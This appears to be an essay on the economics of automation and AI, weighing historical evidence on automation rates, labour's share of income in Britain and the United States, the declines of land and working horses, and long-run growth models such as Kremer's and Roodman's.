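In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson looked for a break in more recent data. They used O*NET, a US government database of occupations that includes ratings of how automated each job is, from not at all to completely. Their sample has 1,505 ratings for 832 types of job between 1999 and 2019.

Pay, employment and two well-known measures of vulnerability to automation explained about 15 per cent of the variation in jobs' automation ratings. The 25 most useful job characteristics in the database explained about 55 per cent. These 25 fitted traditional kinds of automation, and they predicted the ratings as well at the end of the period as at the beginning. If machine learning had started to automate different kinds of work, other characteristics should have become important. Jobs became somewhat more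 automated because they had changed in ways that suited traditional automation. Increases in automation predicted neither changes in pay nor changes in employment.

These ratings are useful evidence because they don't depend on a list of tasks or a language model, but they are better evidence about the pattern of automation than about its pace. They are subjective, and a job rated highly automated in 1999 might have seemed only moderately automated to a rater in 2019. If raters' standards rose along with technology, the ratings would understate any acceleration.

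The pattern also held over a longer period. *Technology and Labor Markets*, by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, found that technical change throughout the twentieth century raised demand for occupations with more education, higher pay and more women. Their model predicts that AI will instead favour less educated, lower-paid and more male-dominated occupations. If so, a change in which workers lose out might become visible while the overall automation rate still looked normal. But the same change could happen without a takeoff if AI took over office work at the same pace as earlier machines took over factory work.

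### Extending the trend

At 1.7 per cent a year, the share of tasks left to people would fall from 19 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent around 2061 and 5 per cent around 2101. Reaching 1 per cent would take

ln(19/1) / 0.017 ≈ 170 years

which is close to the year 2200. At the 4.2 per cent a year of computers and electronics it would take 70 years, and at half of ChatGPT's rate about 350. A constant rate never brings the share to zero, so the trend contains no date for full automation.

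Bayesian Investor rejects this kind of extrapolation, arguing that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when it moved from systems built for one task to systems that transfer what they learn between tasks, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show the effect. The objection about dates is a good one. If the automation rate had doubled at the start of 2024, people would have about 17 per cent of tasks left at the end of 2026 instead of 18, a difference too small for such rough estimates to detect. A steady rate up to 2023 is therefore compatible with an acceleration that has already begun.

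The post predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at every task that growth requires, which would take a very large change. If that covers nearly all tasks, and people's share is to fall to 1 per cent by then, firms would have to automate about a third of the remaining tasks every year from 2023 onwards. That is twenty times the historical rate for private business and eight times the rate in computers and electronics, the fastest sector on record.

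## What have wages and the labour share done during two centuries of automation?

Any estimate of the share of tasks that have been automated depends on how someone has listed the tasks. Pay and incomes are easier to observe, and historians can trace them in Britain back to the first cotton mills.

In units of output, a worker's pay is

wage = labour share × output per worker

so pay keeps up with productivity only while the labour share holds. If the share fell from 60 to 57 per cent over ten years, pay would grow about half a percentage point a year more slowly than productivity. With productivity growing at 2 per cent a year, workers would still become steadily richer.

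### What each version of the hypothesis predicts

If substitutability means σ, accumulating capital raises the labour share while σ is below one and lowers it once σ is above one. If σ rises slowly, the labour share should therefore hold steady or rise for generations and then fall for good, while wages usually keep rising. Trammell and Korinek note that with σ below one, capital-augmenting progress would eventually push the labour share to 100 per cent, but that the share has fallen in recent decades, especially in the most automated industries.

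If substitutability means β, the share can move either way at any stage. Automating a task takes it away from workers, which Restrepo calls the displacement effect, and makes it cheaper, which he calls the productivity effect. For a firm that automates, the proportional change in its labour share is roughly

−d + (1−ε) × s × d × π

Here d is the fraction of the workers' tasks that the firm automates, s its labour share, π the proportional saving on each of those tasks, and ε again the elasticity across tasks. Suppose a firm with a labour share of 60 per cent automates a tenth of its workers' tasks and saves 30 per cent on each. With ε at 0.5, the first term is −10 per cent and the second +0.9 per cent, so the labour share falls by 9.1 per cent, to about 54.5 per cent.

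The size of the saving hardly affects the firm's labour share, but it strongly affects wages, because cheaper production raises demand for the work people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace "so-so technologies". Firms that install them shed workers without becoming much more productive, so a series of such machines could hold wages down long before automation is complete.

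Across a whole economy, capital accumulation and new tasks push the labour share back up, so it can fall and recover many times while wages rise for centuries. Wages collapse only if automation proceeds faster than capital accumulates. A fall in the labour share followed by a recovery would fit this version better than it would fit a slow rise in σ, but a lasting fall would fit both.

### Engels' pause

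In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while the mass of workers gained nothing. Robert Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) found that this was only a slight exaggeration. British output per worker rose by 46 per cent from 1780 to 1840, but the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

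By Allen's estimates, the labour share fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the mid-nineteenth, then returned to its old level by 1900. The capital share rose from 20 to over 40 per cent and stayed near that level until the First World War. Labour's gains after 1850 came partly from landowners, whose share fell throughout the century. The rate of return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to over 20 per cent.

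Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. New technology raised the demand for capital, so profits rose. Property owners did most of the saving, so higher profits paid for more investment, and by mid-century the supply of capital had caught up, which ended the pause. His growth accounts support this timing. They imply that capital per worker grew by about 0.4 per cent a year from 1800 to 1830, well behind output per worker at 0.63 per cent. From 1830 to 1860 capital per worker grew by about 1.1 per cent a year, almost as fast as output.

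Allen calls it paradoxical that labour-augmenting technology in his model represents machines that displaced workers. The task model resolves this paradox because automation in that model is itself labour-augmenting. Engels' pause would then be a period in which automation outpaced capital accumulation.

Historians disagree about whether the labour share fell at all. Gregory Clark argued that wages grew faster than Allen's sources suggest and output more slowly, so workers gained the most. Allen found neither of Clark's series convincing. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Nicholas Crafts, 2020) is a more serious challenge because it keeps Allen's data on money wages and updates only the output and price figures, which is enough to remove the long decline in the labour share.

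Much of the difference comes from the choice of price index. Allen divided money wages by the cost of living, which shows what workers could buy. The labour share depends instead on the wage relative to the price of what workers produce. British factories made goods such as cotton cloth, which were rapidly getting cheaper, while workers spent much of their pay on food. If the price of cloth falls by a fifth and everything else stays the same, a weaver's wage buys no more bread, but the employer must sell 25 per cent more cloth to pay it. Crafts finds that from 1770 to 1840 output per worker rose by 44 per cent, while wages rose by 27 per cent relative to the cost of living and by 40 per cent relative to the price of output.

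These are three estimates of labour's share of British national income, with Clark's and Allen's as Crafts reports them:

| Year | Allen | Crafts | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 57% | 61% | 58% |
| 1800 | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| 1830 | 50% | 61% | 62% |
| 1860 | 44% | 60% | 65% |

In Crafts' figures, profits rose from 17 per cent of income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 22 per cent to under 9 per cent. He describes this as a redistribution from the old rich to the new rich.

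Allen had anticipated the problem with prices, and his calculation in current prices, which avoids it, still showed the labour share falling from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But that calculation used older GDP figures, and his later estimates, from contemporary tables of income by social class, put the share at 57 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. Crafts' version of the nineteenth century therefore seems more likely. His data show a smaller pause between 1770 and 1800, when the labour share fell from 61 to 56 per cent.

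If the pause came in the eighteenth century, it was too early for steam power to have caused it. Crafts attributes only 0.01 percentage points of annual productivity growth to steam before 1800, and 0.02 points from 1800 to 1830. The contribution reached 0.41 points only after 1850, nearly a century after James Watt's patent, and by then wages were growing well. Steam is a good precedent for a technology that takes generations to show up in national statistics, but not for one that quickly takes income from workers.

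Individual trades fared much worse. When machines took over spinning, yarn became plentiful and handloom weavers were in great demand. Their number rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and their weekly pay from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then the power loom spread, and by 1830 weekly pay was back to 75 pence. By 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers remained. Mechanising one task had raised wages in the next until machines took over that one too. Displaced workers in Britain had other options because new occupations were growing, but they would have none if machines took over all work at once. The share of British families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6 per cent in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846.

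### Labour shares over seven centuries

Trammell and Korinek cite *Inequality in Pre-Industrial Europe (1260–1850)* (Federico, Nuvolari and Vasta, 2021) for the view that the labour share had no clear long-run trend, but the paper emphasises large fluctuations. Labour received about 52 per cent of English income before the Black Death, more than 60 per cent in the late fifteenth century, 40 per cent in 1600 and 63 per cent in 1667. The share was at its lowest in 1798 and recovered to 46.5 per cent by 1838. The level is well below Crafts' estimates, but the low point and recovery come at similar times.

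Machines had little to do with most of these swings. The plague made workers scarce, and in the seventeenth century people worked more days a year. In Holland the labour share fell from 80 per cent in 1442 to 31 per cent in 1795. A ten-point change over a few decades is therefore not, by itself, a sign of unusual technology, although land provided far more of the income in those economies than it does today.

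*Capital Shares and Income Inequality* (Bengtsson and Waldenström, 2018) compiles series on capital's share of income for 21 countries, with some series starting in the mid-nineteenth century. The shares follow no common path. After depreciation, capital mostly received 20 to 30 per cent of income, but a fifth of the observations lie below 15 or above 40 per cent. John Maynard Keynes had thought the share's stability "a bit of a miracle", but he looked only at Britain and the United States from the 1910s to the 1930s.

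Self-employment makes the older figures hard to interpret, because a farmer's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on land and equipment. Suppose that two thirds of income is pay for work, among the self-employed and in companies alike, and that half of all income goes to people who run their own farms and shops. Employees' wages are then only a third of total income. If everyone later takes a job with a company, recorded wages double to two thirds, though labour's real share has not changed. Employees' pay rose from 55 per cent of American income in 1900 to 67 per cent in 1957, a period of rapid mechanisation, partly because people left farming. Bengtsson and Waldenström usually count two thirds of self-employment income as pay for work, which is a reasonable assumption but has not been measured.

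### The recent decline

*Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) reports that the labour share has fallen by about six percentage points worldwide since 1980, with declines in most of Europe and Asia and in emerging markets. In the United States it fell by about seven points between the Second World War and 2022, and it fell in the great majority of industries.

The labour share fell later in the United States than the worldwide figure suggests. Conversable Economist's *declining labor share measurement and causes* (2024), a blog post on the official series, notes that the US share also dropped in the early 1980s and early 1990s but recovered both times. It did not recover after the drop of the early 2000s and settled at about 57 per cent, down from 64.

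The labour share has fallen further since. In the third quarter of 2026 workers received 52.7 per cent of output in the non-farm business sector, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Statisticians revise these figures, so the recent part of the fall may prove somewhat larger or smaller. If workers received 64 per cent of the same output, hourly pay would be about 21 per cent higher.

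A simpler measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, shows a similar pattern. It was 49.6 per cent in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which uses Commerce Department figures. That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half. The national accounts for 2019 that Karabarbounis reproduces give a ratio of about 53 per cent.

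Workers have not become poorer in absolute terms. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, American productivity rose by 2.4 per cent and real hourly pay by 0.7 per cent. This resembles the pattern Allen described, with pay rising more slowly than output, though the pay figure is adjusted using consumer prices, so Crafts' point about price indexes applies here too.

### Displacement and reinstatement

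In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure how much of this was due to automation. They start from the total wage bill per person in the United States, which grows with productivity and also changes when the economy shifts between industries with different labour shares or when firms respond to changes in the relative price of labour and capital. After subtracting these effects, they attribute the remaining change in each industry's labour share to a change in which tasks people do. They count a negative remainder over a five-year window as displacement by automation and a positive one as reinstatement, meaning new tasks for people.

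| Effect on labour demand, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | +2.4% | +1.5% |
| Displacement | −0.5% | −0.7% |
| Reinstatement | +0.5% | +0.35% |

In the first period new tasks made up for automation almost exactly, which fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation of the Kaldor facts. In the second, displacement exceeded reinstatement by 0.35 percentage points a year, or about 10 per cent over thirty years. That is nearly as large as the proportional fall in the official labour share from 64 to 57 per cent. However, annual growth in labour demand was about 1.2 percentage points lower in the second period than in the first, and slower productivity growth accounts for more than two thirds of the difference. Much of the second period's automation may have been "so-so", meaning that it displaced workers but raised productivity little.

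The method's weakness is that it measures displacement as a remainder. If car makers gained market power and raised their prices, the labour share in car making would fall, and the calculation would count the fall as automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo find more displacement in industries that adopted more robots or had more routine jobs, so the remainder partly reflects automation, but it probably overstates automation's effect. The calculation also misses automation and new tasks when their effects cancel out within an industry.

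David Autor and Anna Salomons studied a related question in *Is Automation Labor-Displacing?* (2018), using four decades of industry data from rich countries. They treated TFP growth in the same industry across many countries at once as a sign of technical progress. When productivity rose in an industry, employment and the labour share there both fell. Industries that bought its cheaper products then expanded, overall demand rose, and employment elsewhere grew by more than the number of jobs lost. The labour share did not recover in the same way. TFP growth covers much more than automation, since a better-organised factory raises it too, but the results still show that employment can look healthy while labour's share of income falls.

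Autor and Salomons could account for a substantial part of the aggregate decline in the labour share, but not for its acceleration after 2000. Jones and Tonetti's automation rate hardly changed around that date, so it doesn't explain the acceleration either. Something else must have changed, perhaps the supply of new tasks or something unrelated to automation.

### Rival explanations

Grossman and Oberfield, in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, refer to a vast literature on measuring and explaining the decline. Some of the proposed explanations concern what the statistics count as labour income. In Karabarbounis's figures for 2019, employees received 53 per cent of GDP if all other income counts as capital's. Leaving out production taxes and self-employment income, which nobody knows how to divide between labour and capital, raises labour's share to 62 per cent. Also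 subtracting depreciation raises it to about 76 per cent. These choices change the level by far more than the share has fallen, so a gradual change in any of these items can produce an apparent trend.

The official American series for the labour share assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly wage as employees. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin concluded in 2013 that about a third of the decline in that series came from the way statisticians estimate self-employed earnings. Karabarbounis prefers to assume that the self-employed have the same labour share as everyone else, or to look only at corporations, where the problem does not arise. The share has fallen in corporations too, so most of the decline is real.

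Almost all the income from housing counts as capital income, because a house produces shelter with hardly any labour. If housing grows from 8 to 10 per cent of output and labour receives 65 per cent of everything else, the overall labour share falls by 1.3 points even if machines replace no workers. Matthew Rognlie argued in 2015 that housing accounts for the entire long-run rise in capital's share of net income. This is a good objection to using total capital income as evidence of automation, but it does not explain the labour share's record low in the official series, which leaves out owner-occupied housing.

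Computers and software wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings, so firms now spend more of their revenue on replacing capital. Suppose workers always receive 75 per cent of income after depreciation. If depreciation rises from 13 to 16 per cent of output, their share of gross output falls from about 65 to 63 per cent. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng attribute the whole decline in the American labour share to the way national accounts treat software and research as investment, which adds to recorded capital income. But firms buy much of that software to do work that clerks once did. These explanations therefore overlap with automation, and subtracting their effects would remove some of the substitution of capital for labour that the hypothesis concerns.

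**Market power.** When firms charge more than their costs, the labour share equals labour's share of costs divided by the ratio of price to cost. If labour makes up 65 per cent of costs, a rise in the average mark-up from 10 to 20 per cent lowers the labour share from 59 to 54 per cent. A modest increase in market power could therefore explain most of the decline. National accounts do not separate monopoly profits from the earnings of machines. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, American non-financial corporations' profits per unit of output rose by 18.7 per cent and their labour costs per unit fell by 0.8 per cent, but either market power or automation could have caused these changes.

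Trade lowers the labour share at home when companies move their most labour-intensive work abroad. Elsby and colleagues considered this the leading explanation for the decline in the United States, and the timing fits the growth of imports from China after 2000. It fits the rest of the world less well, because the countries that received the work should have seen their labour shares rise, but Karabarbounis reports declines in emerging markets too.

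Added together, these explanations account for more than the whole fall. A third of the fall for self-employment, two points for depreciation and five for mark-ups come to more than nine points, but the labour share fell by only seven between about 2000 and the early 2020s. Some of the causes must therefore be smaller than these examples suggest, or they must partly overlap. Better software, for instance, might let a retailer both replace clerks and drive out competitors, lowering the labour share through automation and market power together. Karabarbounis thinks the most plausible origin is technology, acting partly through cheaper capital and partly through changes in product markets, but acknowledges that this may not be the dominant view among economists. Automation probably caused a substantial part of the decline, but nobody can yet say whether that part is a quarter or three quarters.

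### A late stage or a separate episode?

The recent decline in the labour share looks more like a separate episode than the late stage of a centuries-long trend. The share did not drift downwards through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and the one large fall of the British industrial era later reversed, on Allen's figures. The lasting decline in the United States began around 2000, when the estimated automation rate was about the same as before.

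For a rise in σ above one to explain a decline this large, capital would have had to grow implausibly fast relative to labour. If σ had been 1.25 since 2000, accumulation alone could have lowered the labour share from 64 to 52.7 per cent only if productivity-adjusted capital had grown tenfold relative to productivity-adjusted labour, or about 9 per cent a year faster. Even with a σ of 2, it would have had to grow about 3.6 per cent a year faster. Jones and Tonetti's estimates of A_L and A_K point in the opposite direction. A shift of tasks from people to capital, or one of the rival explanations, is far more plausible.

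The task version leaves more room for doubt, because a long period of stability can come before the end. If automation has begun to outrun both capital and new tasks, the first sign would be a falling labour share with wages still rising, which is what the data show. But the decline has been slow. Since 2000 the official share has fallen by about 0.75 per cent of its value each year, and at that rate it would take more than ninety years to halve. If productivity grew by 2 per cent a year, wages would still rise by about 1.25 per cent a year.

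The labour share could also recover. According to Allen, Britain's labour share declined for more than half a century before capital caught up and workers regained what they had lost. The American decline has lasted about half as long.

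## Did land and working horses lose their importance with advance notice?

No economy has yet stopped needing human labour, so there are no statistics from the period before such a change. But Britain stopped relying on land for most of its energy, and later stopped using horses for transport and farm work. Both inputs had once seemed indispensable, and enough data survive in each case to examine what a careful observer could have noticed in advance.

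### How scarce land held wages down

Before industrialisation, a growing population had to feed itself from the same land. People ploughed poorer soil or worked the good soil harder, so each additional worker produced less than the one before. Land also supplied wool, timber, firewood and fodder, so its scarcity limited nearly every kind of production.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, begin with a production function that includes only land and labour:

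Y = A Z^λ L^(1−λ)

Z is the amount of land, which never changes, A is productivity, and λ is again the weight of land in production. If employers pay workers what the last one adds to output, the wage is

w = (1−λ) × A × (Z/L)^λ

λ measures how strongly wages rise when the population falls. The estimate comes from the Black Death, which killed about a third of the English for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives a λ of 0.70, which means that halving the population raises the wage by 62 per cent.

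Population and wages in England moved along this curve for about three centuries. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by around 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown much in between, wages would have been higher in 1630. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before about 1600. They estimate that it grew 2 per cent per decade from then until 1800, and 5 per cent per decade from 1810 to 1860.

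### Flat rents and a growing population

Their full model adds capital, with weight a, and lets the weights change after 1760. Rents reveal the change, because in this model

total rent / total wages = λ / (1 − λ − a)

England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and wages rose too. If the weights of land, capital and labour in production had stayed constant, rents would have more than tripled. They increased only modestly, so land must have become less important. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's weight, λ, fell from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860, while the weights of capital and labour each rose from 0.23 to about 0.35.

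Doubling both capital and labour raised output by 38 per cent with the old weights and by 64 per cent with the new ones. If λ had stayed constant, productivity would have had to grow by 16 per cent per decade after 1800, instead of 5 per cent, to explain the data. So about two thirds of what would otherwise look like faster technical progress came from the economy becoming less dependent on land.

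The escape also increased how much a given rate of progress could raise wages. In a version of the model that lets days worked vary, productivity growth of 6 per cent per decade eventually raises wages fourfold if land keeps its pre-industrial weight, but 19-fold if land has its 1860 weight. Falling dependence on one scarce input can make a moderate rate of progress far more powerful, and in the claim about takeoff that input is labour.

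The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. Taken literally, the early weights imply that landowners received more than twice as much income as workers, whereas Crafts' national accounts for 1770 imply that landowners received about a third as much as workers. Bouscasse and colleagues note that λ exceeds land's share of income if land and labour are gross complements, but their suggested elasticity of 0.66 explains only part of the gap. Trade may also explain some of the decline, because British mills spun cotton grown in America, so foreign land was partly replacing English land.

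### What an observer could have measured

Coal is the usual explanation for the escape from land. The historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, calls earlier economies "organic" because plants provided their food, raw materials and heat, and fed the people and animals that did the work. Coal let England draw on plant growth from the distant past. These are Wrigley's figures for energy use in England and Wales, from an article for VoxEU, with the shares calculated from them:

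| Decade | Energy used (petajoules a year) | From coal | From draught animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560s | 65 | 11% | 32% |
| 1600s | 78 | 19% | 27% |
| 1650s | 117 | 33% | 24% |
| 1700s | 169 | 50% | 19% |
| 1750s | 231 | 61% | 15% |
| 1800s | 517 | 79% | 7% |
| 1850s | 1,835 | 92% | 3% |

Coal already supplied half of all energy a century before the fastest productivity growth began. The nearest equivalent to an automation rate is the annual decline in the share of energy from sources other than coal. The decline was about 0.5 per cent from the 1650s to the 1750s, 1.2 per cent over the next fifty years and 1.9 per cent over the fifty after that. Somebody who had the first two figures in 1800 could have seen that the decline was accelerating.

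But coal use per head grew at a remarkably steady rate, doubling roughly every half-century from Tudor times to the 1850s. An observer who tracked that series would have seen no break at all. Both calculations use the same data, and only hindsight shows which was more informative. (Nobody at the time could have made either, since historians compiled the figures much later.)

Total energy was also a misleading measure for most of the period. Until the early eighteenth century, coal could provide heat but not motion, which still came mainly from muscles. Ironmakers also needed decades of trial and error before they could smelt with coal. In 1700 coal had half the energy market but had replaced hardly any of the work of horses and labourers. The automated share, β, is misleading in the same way if the remaining tasks are the ones that limit growth.

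Wages would have been a misleading guide. They fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, and Bouscasse and colleagues explain this part of Engels' pause by rapid population growth, which cancelled the gains from productivity. Rents relative to wages were probably the best economic indicator. However, the model assumes λ was constant before the 1760s, because data on rents and capital start too late, so it cannot show whether land had begun to lose its importance earlier.

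An observer would also have had to distinguish the Industrial Revolution from earlier bursts of growth that faded, such as those of Song China and Holland's golden age. Wrigley thinks the important puzzle is why growth did not stop this time, since all past experience suggested it would. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all dismissed the possibility of lasting growth. In 1817, when coal already supplied around four fifths of the country's energy, Ricardo believed that the limited productivity of land would eventually depress profits for good.

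Their reasoning was sound for the economy they described, but they wrongly assumed that growth would always need more from the land. Better statistics on wages or output would not have corrected that mistake.

### A switch between two technologies

Land's importance need not decline gradually before growth begins. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 2002) models an economy in which firms can choose between two technologies. The "Malthus" technology uses land, labour and capital, while the "Solow" technology needs no land. At first only the Malthus technology is profitable, and population growth absorbs the gains from technical progress. Once the Solow technology improves enough, firms adopt it and living standards rise.

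If the Solow technology produces A_S K^a L^(1−a), where A_S is its productivity, firms start to use it when

A_S ≥ (r/a)^a × (w/(1−a))^(1−a)

The right-hand side is what the capital and labour would cost per unit of output if A_S were one. Suppose A_S has to double to reach this level and grows by 0.5 per cent a year. Doubling then takes about 140 years, during which wages stay flat and land keeps its share of income. Land's share starts to fall only once firms have begun to switch to the better technology.

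Only an engineer's estimate could give warning, as with robots that are not yet worth building. Hansen and Prescott call the transition inevitable if productivity keeps growing. But Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity had not grown for at least 350 years. Growth of 0.4 per cent per decade would also fit their data, but at that rate A_S would take more than 1,700 years to double.

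### Is labour like land?

Some writers on AI see the history of land as a precedent for labour. From 1600 to 1800, trade and early industry expanded but still depended on land, until steam power removed that limit. They argue that information technology has likewise expanded since about 1970 while depending on labour, and that AI could remove that limit. Growth would accelerate if AI came to provide most of the economy's output and the whole supply chain behind it needed little labour.

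Coal freed the economy from land because mines take up little of it, whereas charcoal needed forests. For AI, a useful measure of the second condition is the share of the cost of AI services that goes to workers, including those who design chips, build data centres and generate electricity. If that share stays high, AI may still be valuable, but it cannot expand independently of the workforce.

An input's share of income can decline slowly even during one of the largest economic changes on record. On Crafts' figures, landowners' share of British income fell by about 1 per cent of its value a year from 1770 to 1860, not much faster than the American labour share has fallen since 2000. But the American decline has lasted a quarter of a century, compared with ninety years for land, and it has several rival explanations.

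Labour is harder to replace than land. Land mainly provided food, materials and energy, and coal could take over much of the energy. People do a far wider range of things, and the tasks AI still couldn't do might hold back growth long after it had taken over most of the others. The analogy between land and labour works best if AI is as general a substitute for thinking as coal was for firewood and muscle.

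The precedent is also a single transition, and historians disagree about its causes. Productivity growth began around 1600, long before steam engines, and Bouscasse and colleagues list the Reformation, printing, foreign trade and the rise of independent farmers among the possible reasons. Their estimate of λ falls sharply from the 1760s, although Crafts found that steam added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830. Imports and coal burnt for heat could each explain part of that fall. The case is good evidence that substituting away from a scarce input can raise growth, but weaker evidence that a single new technology was responsible.

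### Working horses

Steam power did not put horses out of work. The number of horses in Britain grew from just over a million in 1811 to more than 3 million in 1901, according to the National Army Museum's *Horse power in the First World War*. Gregory Clark puts the peak at 3.25 million working horses in England in 1901, in a passage reproduced with the photograph *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. The human population also roughly tripled, so there were about as many horses per person in 1901 as in 1811.

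Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, explains why the use of railways and horses grew together. Trains and ships carried goods over long distances, and horses carried them on the short journeys at either end. People in growing cities also wanted horse-drawn buses, trams and carriages.

Suppose a consignment once took ten days of a horse's work on the road and one more for local delivery. A railway eliminates the ten days on the road. If cheaper freight then increases the number of consignments twentyfold, the total work for horses rises by 82 per cent. Railway haulage and local delivery are gross complements here, so mechanising one raises demand for the other. Once a motor van takes over local delivery too, no increase in trade raises demand for horses. Handloom weavers had gone through the same sequence.

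Statistics from the 1890s would have given mixed signals about whether working horses were losing their importance. Draught animals' share of energy had fallen from about a third in the 1560s to 3 per cent in the 1850s, which was far too early to serve as a warning. Anyone who relied on this measure in 1800 would have failed to foresee that the number of horses would triple over the next century.

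The price of a horse is the closest thing to a wage, since buyers pay for the work they expect from the animal. The London and South Western Railway paid £54 17s for a horse in 1872, up 23 per cent from £44 10s for the same type five years earlier, which suggests strong demand. Prices can also reflect expected changes in technology, but only over the few years that a horse remains useful, and these two prices come from long before motor vehicles.

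Horses were replaced quickly in some uses and slowly in others. SPANA, a charity for working animals, reports that London needed more than 300,000 horses in 1900 and that horse buses and trams had disappeared there by 1915. The agricultural census, as published on the website Vision of Britain, counted 1.09 million horses on farms in 1901 and still 0.78 million in 1931. *The Saving of the Railway Horse*, from Jane Badger Books, reports that railway companies owned a peak of 27,826 horses in 1913 and 9,077 in 1945, and that the last one retired in 1967.

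Clark puts the number of working horses at fewer than 2 million by 1924, though the First World War contributed to the fall. The long rise in numbers before then gave no sign of it. But someone who watched horses being replaced on London's buses after 1900 could have had decades of notice that the same would happen on farms and in goods yards. If AI replaces people as unevenly, the first occupations it takes over completely may be more informative than national averages. They would lose that advantage if the same system could do most jobs at once.

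Horses did little besides pull and carry, so they had no other work to turn to once engines could do both cheaply. People can learn new work, own the machines that replace them and vote for governments that tax the proceeds. Falling demand for horses showed up as a smaller population, because owners bred fewer, whereas falling demand for people would show up in wages and employment.

One part of the comparison does carry over to people. Clark points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. Economists often reassure workers that there will always be something for them to do, but even if that is true, the work may not pay enough to live on. In Korinek and Suh's models, the same could happen to people if wages fall to what a cheap machine earns.

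### Growth over thousands of years

These two transitions took place during a much longer acceleration. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) studies world population over a million years. Before modern times, better technology mostly led to more people instead of higher incomes, so population growth is a rough measure of technical progress. Population growth averaged less than 0.001 per cent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it reached 2 per cent.

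Kremer's explanation is that more people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Technology then grows in proportion to population, and because technology limits population, population growth is also proportional to population. His main regression gives approximately

population growth (per cent a year) = 0.52 × population (in billions)

Regions that had no contact with one another before 1500 provide a separate test. Those with more land, and so more people, had made faster technical progress.

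Such a formula makes the population infinite in a finite time, about 63 years if it starts from the 3 billion people of 1960. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did a similar calculation and got Friday 13 November 2026. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the biologist Joel Cohen says the date was partly a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the estimate had a margin of five and a half years either way. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, finds that their formula tracked world population until the 1990s.

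Kremer's equation then failed because people with higher incomes had fewer children. For a population of more than 8 billion, it now predicts population growth of over 4 per cent a year, several times the actual rate. The pattern had held for millennia but broke down within a few decades because of a factor that had mattered little before.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) repeated the exercise with the value of world output since 10,000 BC and allowed for random shocks. Output can grow explosively if people reinvest in technology as well as in everything else. In one example, labour, capital, skills, technology and output all start at one unit. After a generation of investment, the four inputs have each doubled. Twice the labour, capital and skills with twice the technology produce four times the output. The next round of investment is therefore four times as large, so each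 input triples to six units and output rises to 36.

Roodman's model, fitted to the historical data, puts the median date for infinite output at 2047. He treats this result as a sign that the world economy has tended towards instability over the long run, and considers AI the most plausible source of another explosion in growth. He does not take the result literally, because resources run out and inventions take time to spread.

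These results are less independent of Kremer's than they look. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so estimates of world output before then are largely population estimates multiplied by a constant income. The model also underpredicts growth in the nineteenth century, when output was higher than in at least 90 per cent of its simulations, and overpredicts it since 1990. A few long eras of fairly steady growth, with abrupt changes between them, might describe the same history as well as one smooth acceleration.

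Both descriptions undermine the assumption that 2 per cent growth is permanent. The leading economies have grown at about that rate for a century and a half, a small part of the twelve thousand years in Roodman's data. An economist in 1590 could have pointed to a longer record of no productivity growth.

Growth could also slow. Kremer discusses a version of his model, based on work by Charles Jones, in which new ideas become harder to find. Technical progress then depends on how fast the population grows, and population growth has halved since 1968. Machines that could do research would remove that dependence, because higher output could again pay for more researchers, as it once supported more people. But we can hardly tell from the long-run record when this might happen. The 95 per cent range around Roodman's date runs from 2031 to 2063, and it assumes the model is right, even though the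 model has overestimated growth for thirty years.

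## What do models fitted to past automation predict?

Roodman projected the future from past world output alone, whereas Jones and Tonetti project automation itself. They estimate that American business has automated about 1.7 per cent of its remaining tasks each year, based on ChatGPT's reading of the historical literature, and build this estimate into a growth model that runs forward from 2020.

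In the model, the economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research. Research adds to a stock of ideas, Q, which grows at the rate

growth of Q = constant × R^λ / Q^(1−φ)

where R is research spending. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, following work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on how much harder ideas have become to find. With these values, research spending must grow by 3 per cent a year just to keep ideas growing by 1 per cent.

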